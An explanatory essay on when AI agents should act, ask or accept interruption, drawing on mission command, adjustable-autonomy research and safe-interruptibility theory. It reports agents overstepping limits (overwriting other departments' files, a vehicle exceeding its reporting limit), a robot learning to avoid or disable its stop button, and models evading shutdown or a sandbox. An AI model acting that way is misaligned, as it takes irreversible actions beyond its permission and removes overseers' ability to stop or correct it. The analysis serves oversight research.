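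| Critical information requirements | The first list | As old decisions pass and new ones come up |
| Decision points | The decisions the commander expects | When the expected choices change |

Under mission command, the purpose is the most stable part of an order, and nearly everything else can change. People who supervise agents with fixed checkpoints often fix the steps instead and leave the purpose unwritten.

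Commanders are also supposed to keep reassessing how much control to exert, based on risk, training, trust and how closely units must work together. In a helicopter assault, the flight and landing need precise timing, so the orders for them are detailed, while the orders for the ground fighting can be looser. Commanders never delegate certain decisions. The data manager could likewise leave the copying to the agent and keep the decision to switch off the old database.

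### When the plan stops fitting

Under the manual, subordinates follow their orders until they realise the orders no longer suit the situation. They then ask whether a change would further the commander's intent, and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination with the wider operation. If there is time, they contact the commander before making the change. If they are unsure whether to ask or to seize a passing opportunity, they should act, provided they stay within the intent.

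Where possible, subordinates also report what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander refuses. If the commander doesn't reply, they go ahead, whereas an approval gate would make them wait. This default suits the military because a unit that waits under fire may miss its chance or lose soldiers. Under American field regulations from 1941, inaction warranted more severe censure than an error of judgement.

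Few office tasks are like that. The agent in the migration could have waited several hours for permission to overwrite the shared folder, and the worst likely result would have been a late finish. If it had told the manager what it intended to do and gone ahead after ten minutes without a reply, the other departments would still have lost their files. A firm that borrows from mission command should therefore choose the default for each kind of action by comparing the harm from waiting with the harm from a mistake.

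### An experiment with four battalions

Mission command depends on subordinates reading the commander's intent correctly when the plan fails. Shattuck and Woods (2000) tested whether they do in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*. The participants were a battalion commander and four company commanders from each of four active-duty US Army battalions. The battalion commanders and their staffs wrote orders for a simulated operation, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then wrote their own orders and briefed them back. Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* reports that each level had a week to prepare, and that the company commanders thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

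An investigator then read the orders and, for each battalion, wrote two events that the plan didn't cover. In one, something blocked the companies from completing their assigned mission, though they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander described the response he expected. The company commanders reasoned aloud on video about what they would do, and their battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether each answer matched his intent.

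Sixteen company commanders each faced two events, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders counted 17 matches, or 53%. Shattuck and Woods removed three in which the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected answer by luck, and three in which the decision was substantially different but the battalion commander had accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. That left 11 matches, or 34%.

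The 34% figure may be too strict. Mission command is supposed to allow different methods, so a different decision based on the right reasoning isn't obviously a failure. Counting the three decisions of that kind as successes would give 14 of 32, or 44%. The study also used the battalion commander's expectation as the standard, although a company commander might sometimes have had a better idea. Every event broke the plan, so the results don't show how often subordinates go wrong in general. The study had no comparison group without a statement of intent, so it doesn't show how much the statements helped.

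Even the generous figure of 53% is low for officers with a common profession, a written statement of intent and a backbrief. The backbrief may have helped less because it dealt with the plan, while the trouble arose in situations the plan did not cover. Shattuck saw no sign that company commanders who had worked longer for their battalion commander did better. Their time under him ranged from a week to 21 months, though 16 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

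The successful company commanders first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The unsuccessful ones generally didn't mention the intent. Some refused to act without more information, some overlooked information they had, and some stuck to their assigned mission while an event nearby threatened the whole operation. One planned a move he had no time to complete. The two levels of command sometimes disagreed about what a term such as "delay" meant.

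Shattuck and Woods also blame the way commanders write their intent. Army officers learned to include a purpose, a method and an end state, but in these orders the method was often so specific that it was no help once something unexpected blocked that path. Shattuck and Woods recommend describing the range of acceptable solutions instead. For example, an agent told that "every current customer is in the new database" when the job is done has more room to find another method than one told to "copy the records with the export tool, compare the counts and switch off the old database."

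### Supervision from a distance

Battalions, air traffic control and nuclear power plants are all examples of what Woods and Shattuck (2000), in *Distant Supervision–Local Action Given the Potential for Surprise*, call distant supervision. In each, a supervisor with a broad view works through people who see the local situation but only part of the whole.

Shattuck and Woods draw on earlier research on nuclear plants, which found that operators made two kinds of error when events departed from the procedures. Some kept following the rules after circumstances had changed, and others improvised without the knowledge they needed to do it well. An agent makes the first kind of error when it copies records marked for deletion, and the second when it clears a shared folder to free disk space. Tight central control makes local people less able to adapt, while complete freedom leaves their actions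 coordinated only by chance.

Having to adapt a plan is often the norm. In a 1987 field study of technicians working with a computer system that guided them through problems, the correct path differed from the planned one in 78% of cases. The software was far cruder than today's agents, so the figure is weak evidence about them. But its designers were experts in the work and still couldn't foresee most of the situations the technicians met.

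### What soldiers say goes wrong

Some of the sharpest criticism of mission command comes from inside the armed forces. The U.S. Army manual acknowledges that its 2012 predecessor used the term to mean several things, which left leaders with conflicting expectations. War Room, the Army War College's online journal, argues that better doctrine may not be enough, because distrust and a bureaucratic fear of risk discourage leaders from delegating even at their home bases.

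With live data, commanders are tempted to take back decisions they have delegated. The Marine Corps Association's *A New View of C2 Systems* illustrates this with a squad leader patrolling a crowded marketplace. Headquarters messages his handheld device, telling him to speed up because he is behind schedule and his battalion will record the patrol as late. He looks away from the crowd to read a message about a timetable set before the patrol left. Headquarters can see his position but not the marketplace, so it supervises his pace.

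Air University's *Mission Command*, a digest of research for the US Air Force, warns that AI will strengthen this temptation by giving senior commanders the same information as their subordinates at the front. Shattuck and Woods also warn that a supervisor who tries to direct every local decision soon loses sight of the larger goals, and asks for updates just when the people on the spot are busiest. The second problem matters less for software, because an agent can produce an update with little effort, but the supervisor's attention is still as limited as ever.

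Closer control is sometimes right, though. Widder observes that one soldier's conduct at a checkpoint can decide the political outcome of a peace mission, and that live television makes politicians answer for it immediately. German regulations accept that soldiers have less freedom on such missions. A senior commander may also know something the subordinate doesn't. If the data manager had been watching the migration live, telling the agent who else used the shared folder would have been more useful than choosing its next command.

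### Can people command agents like soldiers?

Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that agents need clear intent and delegated authority because they must keep working when communications fail. Nichols is a US Air Force cyber officer who runs dozens of agents at home to search for underpriced computer hardware. He wants the Department of Defense to place agents under human commanders, qualify them on real missions and make the commanders responsible for the risk. He points out that military orders already define in advance when to abort and when to pass a decision upward.

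In *first contact*, a former British Army intelligence soldier who writes as rob137 (2026) gives a more everyday reason: a commander who manages how every subordinate works becomes a bottleneck for the whole operation. The same is true of a developer with six agents. But both writers argue from personal experience, and Nichols acknowledges that lessons from a basement don't carry over to combat and that only he audits his agents.

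*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the approach with an imagined driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to favour concealment over speed. It must report at once if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey. It repeats the mission back before departing. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2–3% to the journey, so it only informs the commander. When a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, the vehicle sends a message, detects that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway, which the commander approves when the news arrives.

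The reporting limits are well chosen because time and detection matter on any route. The detour is more troubling because the vehicle exceeded its limit without permission. It ended well because the vehicle's judgement was good, but a vehicle that had misread the map would have had the same authority to continue. The risk was justified here because waiting might have killed the patient, but delay is rarely that dangerous when an agent is moving customer records.

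Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise a 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines. In that assessment, the answers were mixed for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to yes, with qualifications for understanding and initiative, and keep the no for mutual trust. Because the story is fiction, it can illustrate how the principles would apply to machines, but it isn't evidence that they apply to real ones. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's side of shared understanding.

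*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) expands on that weakness. An agent built on a language model breaks each instruction into its own goals and reorders them as the context changes, so it ends up reinterpreting the commander's intent. The paper concludes that this risk probably can't be mitigated. But human subordinates reinterpret orders too, and mission command requires them to, as when Sherman turned Grant's aims into a plan of his own. The objection is stronger if it concerns what guides the interpretation. Officers share years of training, yet they matched their commander's intent in only about a third to a half of the episodes. An agent has read far more than any officer, but it may not know who uses a particular folder.

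Trust is also harder to establish with an AI agent. A commander who has watched a lieutenant handle a difficult mission can reasonably expect the lieutenant to manage an easy one, but an agent that succeeds at a hard task may still fail an easy one. Nichols cites METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes people 30 hours, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He recommends qualifying agents task by task. That is sensible for foreseeable work, but commanders rely on intent precisely when an unforeseen task comes up, and there will be no test result for that task. A new model version can also behave differently from the one that was qualified.

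Commanders remain responsible for everything their subordinates do, and the analogy holds up well here because nobody can blame the agent. But human subordinates also answer for their own choices. Nichols concedes that an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind, so the commander must take on the subordinate's share of responsibility too. Developers can train an agent to respect limits, but the commander who gives the orders usually can't. Copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas one soldier's lapse in judgment doesn't affect the judgment of others.

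These differences are a reason to give agents firmer limits than a trusted officer would need. *Synthesized Command & Control*, an article from the US National Defense University, proposes building the commander's intent and constraints into the system so that they apply continuously, without waiting for a person to intervene. The harness can already enforce hard limits, such as which folders the agent may change. Intent is much harder to enforce in software, because a program would have to judge whether an unforeseen action serves it.

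The purpose of a task can also get lost when an agent delegates to sub-agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping oversight coherent during such delegation. Army doctrine handles the equivalent problem by having each commander understand the intent of the commander two levels up. An agent could pass the manager's own words to every sub-agent along with its narrower task, so that the sub-agent copying files also knows that no department may lose any.

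Shattuck and Woods suggest checking whether subordinates understand the intent by applying it to hypothetical situations. This is easier with agents than with officers. A battalion can do it a few times, but a firm can do it hundreds of times before the weekend. Because an agent may not do what it says it would, the firm can run it in a disposable copy of its systems. On Friday the data manager could fill up the disk in that copy and make the export tool fail. If the agent overwrites the shared folder in even a few of those runs, the manager can block its access to that folder before going home.

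## What does adjustable autonomy say about when to hand over a decision?

Under mission command, a subordinate whose plan has failed must judge whether to ask the commander or act on the commander's intent. Researchers who study adjustable autonomy try to calculate which to do. An agent with adjustable autonomy changes how much it decides for itself as the task goes on. It can hand a decision to a person, wait for a reply, and take the decision back if none comes. Each such move is called a transfer of control. Researchers developed the idea for robots, space missions and office software long before language models could use tools. Much of the evidence therefore comes from agents far simpler than today's.

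### Rules that decide once

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes four rules that earlier systems used for handing over decisions. An agent handed over a decision if doing so had higher expected utility than deciding itself (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), if it was very uncertain, if a mistake could cause significant harm, or if it lacked the ability to decide. Two of these rules are still common. An approval gate on deletions follows the harm rule, and a confidence threshold follows the uncertainty rule.

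The uncertainty rule doesn't account for the stakes, so an agent that can't choose between two equally good file names would have to ask. Expected utility can account for the stakes and also for whether the person knows any better than the agent, which the harm rule leaves out. Suppose a calendar assistant reads an email that may be an invitation. Booking the meeting is worth 10 if the user wants it and −10 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking always gets the right answer but subtracts 2 from the value of the outcome. If *p* is the chance that the user wants the meeting, booking is worth 20*p* − 10 and asking is worth 10*p* − 2. The assistant should ask when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, book when it is higher, and do nothing when it is lower.

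LookOut, a calendar program that Horvitz described in 1999, weighed the same three options. But like the example, it assumed the user would reply promptly. Under all four rules, the agent chooses once whether to decide alone or hand over the decision, and if it hands the decision over, it waits. That works when the user is at the screen, but it can fail badly when the user is away and other people are waiting for the decision.

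### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues learned this from Electric Elves, a system they used in their research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but Friday had to infer it from clues such as the position of the user's handheld device.

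When a decision came up, the first version of Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to learn one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. If the rules required it to ask, Friday waited as long as the user took to reply, while the other participants sat in the meeting room, not knowing whether to start.

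The developers then added a limit, so that Friday made the decision itself if the user didn't reply within five minutes. Performance improved, but one Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A decision became more urgent when the user didn't reply, so the limit gave it back to Friday. But these were the very cases Friday had learned to leave to the user, and waiting hadn't improved its judgement.

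The time limit doesn't explain every failure. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It applied a learned rule correctly, but the rule left out the nuisance to everyone else. Like the thirty $400 purchases for the new office, the delays were unacceptable only in total.

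### Planning several handovers

Scerri and colleagues proposed replacing the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a conditional sequence of two kinds of action. One kind gives the decision to someone, perhaps for a limited time. The other gains time by changing arrangements with other people, for instance by postponing a meeting. Friday might ask its user and wait five minutes for an answer, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again, and decide for itself only if the user still hasn't answered. The sequence stops as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

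The value of a sequence depends on four quantities:

- the quality of each party's decision, which reflects both the chance of a mistake and its cost;
- the chance that the person will have replied by a given time;
- the cost of waiting, which rises until some deadline;
- the cost of a delay and the waiting costs it saves.

A decision made at a given moment is worth its quality minus the value lost by waiting until then. The agent calculates the value of the whole sequence by multiplying the value of a decision at each moment by the chance that it comes then, and adding up the results. A delay subtracts a fixed amount but moves the agent further from the deadline, so waiting loses less value.

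In an invented example, the agent's decision is worth 4 and the user's is worth 10. Each minute of waiting subtracts 1, up to a maximum of 15. The user has a 0.6 chance of replying within five minutes, and these replies take two minutes on average. Otherwise the user never replies, and a decision that nobody makes is worth 0.

| Sequence | Value if the user replies (0.6) | Value if the user is silent (0.4) | Expected value |
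|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone at once | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 − 15 = −15 | −1.2 |
| Ask for five minutes, then act | 10 − 2 = 8 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4.4 |

Asking with a time limit is slightly better than acting alone, and both are much better than waiting indefinitely. Suppose that after five minutes without a reply, the agent can postpone the decision. Postponing lowers the value of the outcome by 1, but it stops further losses from waiting and gives the user a 0.5 chance of replying. If the user still doesn't reply, the agent acts. At the five-minute mark, postponing is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, compared with 4 for acting immediately. After subtracting the 5 already lost to waiting, the case where the user doesn't reply within five minutes is worth 1 instead of −1. The whole sequence is therefore worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2.

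Small changes in the numbers can reverse the ranking. If the chance of a reply within five minutes is 0.5, asking with a time limit is worth only 3.5, so the agent should act at once unless it can also use the delay, which raises the value to 4.5. If the agent's own decision is worth −20, because it might cancel a meeting with the director, the five-minute limit gives −5.2, which is worse than waiting indefinitely. The same limit could therefore help with some of Friday's decisions and do harm with others.

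The user's decision may also be worth less than the designer assumes. If a reviewer approves prompts without reading them, their decisions might be worth 6. Asking for five minutes and then acting would then be worth 2, half as much as acting alone. Scerri and colleagues assumed that a user who replied to Friday was right. That was reasonable for a question such as "Will you be at the meeting?", but much less so for a developer's fiftieth permission prompt of the afternoon.

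The mathematics implies that an agent should take back a decision once the harm it expects from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of having the user decide. If the chance of a reply stays the same from minute to minute and the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, because that point never comes. A delay helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, since a user who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time and an unreachable user won't use it. No single sequence is best in every situation, and any given number of delays is optimal in some situation.

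### Turning sequences into a policy

Friday couldn't commit to one sequence in the morning because its user moved around, and users took about five minutes to answer a message on their office computer but about an hour on a handheld device. Scerri and colleagues therefore modeled the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard framework for choosing actions when their results are uncertain.

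Each state in Friday's model included who had control of the decision, whether the user had replied, where the user was, how long remained before the meeting, and how often Friday had already postponed it. Each meeting had about 2,800 possible states. In each one, Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting, or announce whether the user would attend. The model also included the probability that each action would lead to each new state, rewards for a successful meeting, and penalties for keeping people waiting, rescheduling, and interrupting the user.

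An algorithm then computed a policy, which gives the action with the highest expected value in each state, taking into account everything that might follow. Under one policy, Friday asked its user, waited if the user didn't answer, and later, in a particular state, postponed the meeting by 15 minutes. The policy could also favor one long delay over many short ones. The penalties for delaying ruled out a fourth delay.

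The table shows the values that the simpler model of sequences gave for three situations. Higher is better.

| Situation | Act alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

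The figure of 200 quadrillion units of harm is unrealistic. It comes from assuming that the harm from waiting rises exponentially, when real participants would have stopped waiting and gone back to work. The other columns are more informative. For a small meeting, asking the user was well worth it, even when the user was away. For a large meeting with an absent user, asking was no better than acting alone, and postponing made things worse.

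### How well did it work?

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. After the new method replaced the learned rules, the agents never repeated the serious mistakes described above. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

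This is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after comparison in the developers' own research group. It also can't separate the benefit of planned sequences from the benefit of weighing the harm of mistakes, which the learned rules left out. A one-shot rule that gave enough weight to the harm of cancelling on the director might also have prevented that error. Users adapted too, with some arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

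Scerri and colleagues also tested whether complex sequences were useful outside their office. They generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers with different skills and response times. In 70% of cases, the best sequence transferred control more than once. When waiting did almost no harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most competent party and wait. When the harm from waiting rose quickly, it was best to give that party a brief chance to decide and then have the agent act. Complex sequences were most useful between these extremes.

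One of Friday's jobs did not need the complicated method. The agents held auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and someone had to decide when to close the bidding. The auctions were much alike, so the researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that gave the human team leader a chance to choose and then let the agent decide. On records from three past auctions, the two methods closed the bidding within hours of each other. A fixed rule can therefore do as well as a policy when the four quantities hardly change from one decision to the next.

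Higher stakes can also, counterintuitively, make an agent ask its user less often. When the researchers raised the penalty for postponing a meeting, Friday at first asked more often, but beyond a certain point it asked less. If the penalty is very small, Friday can safely postpone, and if it is very large, Friday can safely decide not to. It needs the user most in between. The same pattern appeared when they raised the penalty for keeping participants waiting, but for a less reassuring reason. When that penalty was high, Friday acted alone even though its decisions were poor, because the penalty for waiting for better ones was too great.

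### Limits that users set in advance

A policy is also a plan made before the task starts, but it specifies what to do in each of thousands of situations. When the agent asks therefore depends on the situation, rather than on a step fixed in advance. The policy's designer still has to list those situations. A policy for the weekend migration could specify what to do if the data manager didn't answer within an hour, but it could protect the shared backup folder only if its designer had thought to include file ownership among the facts that define a state.

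Even with a policy that adapted to circumstances, users of the Electric Elves wanted some fixed limits. Some forbade their agent, Friday, to move meetings to lunchtime. Others forbade it to act alone in situations such as when they were in their office at the time of a meeting, because they knew they would always answer. Scerri and colleagues added a tool that let users forbid or require particular states and actions.

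The algorithm looked first for a policy that could never break a prohibition, then for one that met as many requirements as possible, and only then for the highest expected value, so no saving in waiting time could justify a forbidden action. The limits also applied to earlier steps, so Friday couldn't postpone a meeting if doing so might leave Friday in a forbidden state. In the migration, a rule against overwriting other people's files without permission would also have ruled out any earlier step that might leave the agent no choice but to overwrite them.

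Limits alone were not enough to run an agent. The researchers combined ten limits from all the users, more than any one user was able or willing to write. These eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and reduced the average number of available actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5, so Friday still had to choose among several actions. It is sensible for users to set limits and the agent to choose within them, because people can often name a few things they would never accept but can't say in advance what the agent should do in every other case.

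### Many agents and one person

Friday treated each decision as if it were the only one. Scerri and colleagues recognised that this assumption wouldn't hold in general, because a user who is handed many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them quickly. The same applies to a developer who has to answer six coding agents.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that send questions to the same person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time that a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, it can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep working after it asks, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.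 The model penalizes unfinished tasks, searches, notifications and answers.

An agent that has other work to do can benefit from asking sooner. While the manager considers the question, the agent can do work that it would have to do anyway, whereas a search would use up its own time. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, and it ends up needing the manager half the time. With one unit of other work, it should ask immediately, and the chance that it needs the manager rises to 75%. So asking few questions doesn't necessarily mean that agents are using a person's attention well.

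The order in which questions should be answered also depends on the whole queue. In another of the paper's examples, question A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while question B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the manager should answer A first. If a third question arrives that only the manager can answer, the manager should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves the manager free for the third question. A priority score calculated for each task separately can't give the right order in both cases.

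An exact solution becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues approximate it by calculating how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Suppose a manager is available half the time and two agents can't continue without an answer. Each period of waiting adds a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The manager should answer the task with the higher penalty first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the manager adds a penalty of 2 for this pair.

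In simulations of 864 sets of three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking. Wang and colleagues then tested the method with agents that ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, and chose suppliers while a script played the manager. When searches were expensive and the manager was available a quarter of the time, the method cost 11.2% less than a version that ignored competition between tasks, though the saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When searches were expensive but the manager was always available, there was no saving.

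In this test, neither the agents nor the scripted manager made mistakes, and the agents could not go ahead on a guess. The study is therefore useful for deciding whose question comes first, but it doesn't address whether an agent should act when nobody answers, the choice that caused most trouble in the Electric Elves.

### Applying the method to today's agents

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that developers of current agents should use this older research. Their main example is a personal assistant that may move a routine appointment but shouldn't cancel an important meeting, which is almost exactly Friday's problem. They think transfer-of-control methods could govern when a modern agent acts, asks for information, seeks authorization or returns control. But the models would have to allow for uncertainty about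 what a tool will do, whether an action is reversible, what the agent has permission to do, and whether a person is available.

Friday's model covered the last of these well but largely left out the others. When Friday postponed a meeting, the change took effect, whereas an export tool can fail halfway through. Reversibility affects the value of letting the agent decide, because it affects how much harm a mistake does. Permissions affect whom the agent should ask. The data manager, for instance, had no right to approve clearing other departments' files from the shared folder.

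Mirsky and colleagues also want users to be able to limit an agent's resources, tools and scope without specifying every action, much as the Electric Elves' users did for meetings. An agent that earns more autonomy should still respect those limits. They recommend that the software coordinating a task keep a record of who is responsible for what and which commitments are outstanding. When a step fails, the agent could then contact the people affected instead of just trying again. They did not test these proposals in an experiment, and they warn that guarantees proved for a formal model may fail when an agent misreads an instruction, lacks information or uses a tool with unexpected effects.

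Two difficulties remain even if the models improve. First, an agent on a long task has to recognise for itself which decisions to consider handing over, whereas the designers of the Electric Elves gave Friday a list of four kinds. The agent in the migration probably saw the shared folder only as a way to free disk space. Second, the agent needs a reasonable estimate of its own competence. In the worked example, its decision was worth 4 and the best sequence of asking and postponing was worth 5.2. If the agent had overestimated the value of its decision as 6, the calculated value of that sequence would have been 5.6, and the agent would have acted at once without asking anyone.

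## Is the power to interrupt an agent enough?

An agent that overrates its own judgement won't ask for help, so people also need a way to interrupt it. An interruption is a stop or correction that someone imposes at a moment the plan did not set. It avoids the main weakness of a fixed checkpoint, because nobody has to predict where the task will go wrong. The data manager could in principle have stopped the weekend migration just before the agent overwrote the shared folder, but was at home and didn't know the agent was about to do it.

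The best-known theory of interruption deals with a different worry, that the agent might not let anyone stop it. Its main results are in two papers from 2016.

### Agents that learn to avoid interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. In one example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside now yields only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry. By the same process, a robot could learn to disable its stop button, or to seek interruptions if they led to more reward.

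Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, instead of as an event in the world that the agent should learn about. The agent normally follows its own policy. During an interruption it follows another policy, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the edge":

chance of an action = θI × (its chance under the interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (its chance under the agent's own policy)

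I is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the situation and equals 1 when, for example, someone has pressed the button. θ limits how reliably the agent obeys. A learning agent is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and any interruption policy, θ can rise towards 1 on some schedule while the agent's own policy becomes as good as the best policy for an agent that will never be interrupted again. Interruptions may slow the agent's learning but must not permanently bias it.

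Whether an algorithm has this property depends on a detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

Q-learning's target = reward + γ × (estimate for the best next action)

Sarsa's target = reward + γ × (estimate for the next action the agent actually takes)

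γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, the robot has just stepped outside for no immediate reward, and its best next action is worth 10. An operator then interrupts and forces an action worth 2. Q-learning's target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, as it would have been without the interruption. Sarsa's target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so after enough interruptions the robot will rate going outside as a bad idea. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that standard Sarsa isn't. Their repair changes a single line. During an interruption, Sarsa's target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy in place of the forced one.

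The proof requires an agent that keeps trying every action in every situation. An operator who always stopped the robot at the door would keep it from ever learning what the outside is worth, so θ has to start below 1. θ is the probability that the agent obeys a press of the button, so at 0.9 it ignores one press in ten. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, θ after *t* steps is 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps, which may be tolerable in a simulator but not for a real robot near a cliff.

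Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real machine could run this agent, but the proof shows that a very intelligent agent would not necessarily resist interruption. The problem gets harder with several agents, because each may also learn from the others' interruptions, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

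These results apply only loosely to today's agents. Developers commonly train language models with policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Their theorems also concern what an agent learns from past interruptions, but a model that has learned to finish tasks may try to get around its first interruption, much as OpenAI's long-running model got around its sandbox.

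### Why would an agent let a person decide?

An agent that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody has programmed it to preserve itself. In Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which an agent would prefer to leave its off switch working.

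The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It moves first and has three options. It can take the action it has in mind without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The table shows the average result of each choice the robot could make, including deferring to each of three different people.

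| Choice | Average if the action is good (0.7) | Average if the action is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Defer to a judge who passes every good action and stops 13.6% of bad ones | 10 | −17.28 | 1.8 |
| Defer to a judge who stops 13.6% of all actions at random | 8.64 | −17.28 | 0.9 |

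A person who judges perfectly stops the robot's action exactly when it would do harm, so deferring keeps all the gains and avoids all the losses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a person is never worse than the robot's other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would do good or harm. The robot defers because the person's decision gives it information about what the person wants.

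Most of that advantage disappears if the judge stops only 13.6% of bad actions, the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked in Anthropic's experiment. Deferring is then worth only 0.8 more than acting at once. The game doesn't count the judge's time, and subtracting more than 0.8 per decision for it would cancel the benefit. The benefit would also disappear if the judge blocked more than about 12% of good actions.

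Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

benefit of deferring = σ²R − |μ|P

P is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. R measures how sharply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. If the person's decisions don't depend on the action's value, R is zero, and the robot can only lose by deferring. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

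An overconfident robot will treat a competent adult the same way. Suppose the robot in the table believes that its action is good with probability 0.99. It calculates that acting alone is worth 9.7, and that deferring to a judge who stops 13.6% of bad actions and 1% of good ones is worth 9.63, so it acts alone. If the true probability is 0.7, acting alone is worth 1 and deferring is worth 1.75.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more readily but achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A coding agent can choose among a vast number of commands, so the trade-off may be severe.

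### Training models to accept a stop

Current agents don't contain an explicit estimate of their user's preferences that a designer could adjust. Developers instead describe the behaviour they want and train the model towards it. Researchers who have tested current models generally find that the models accept interruption, but some have evaded a shutdown to finish a task.

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* requires the company's own models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). It also ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

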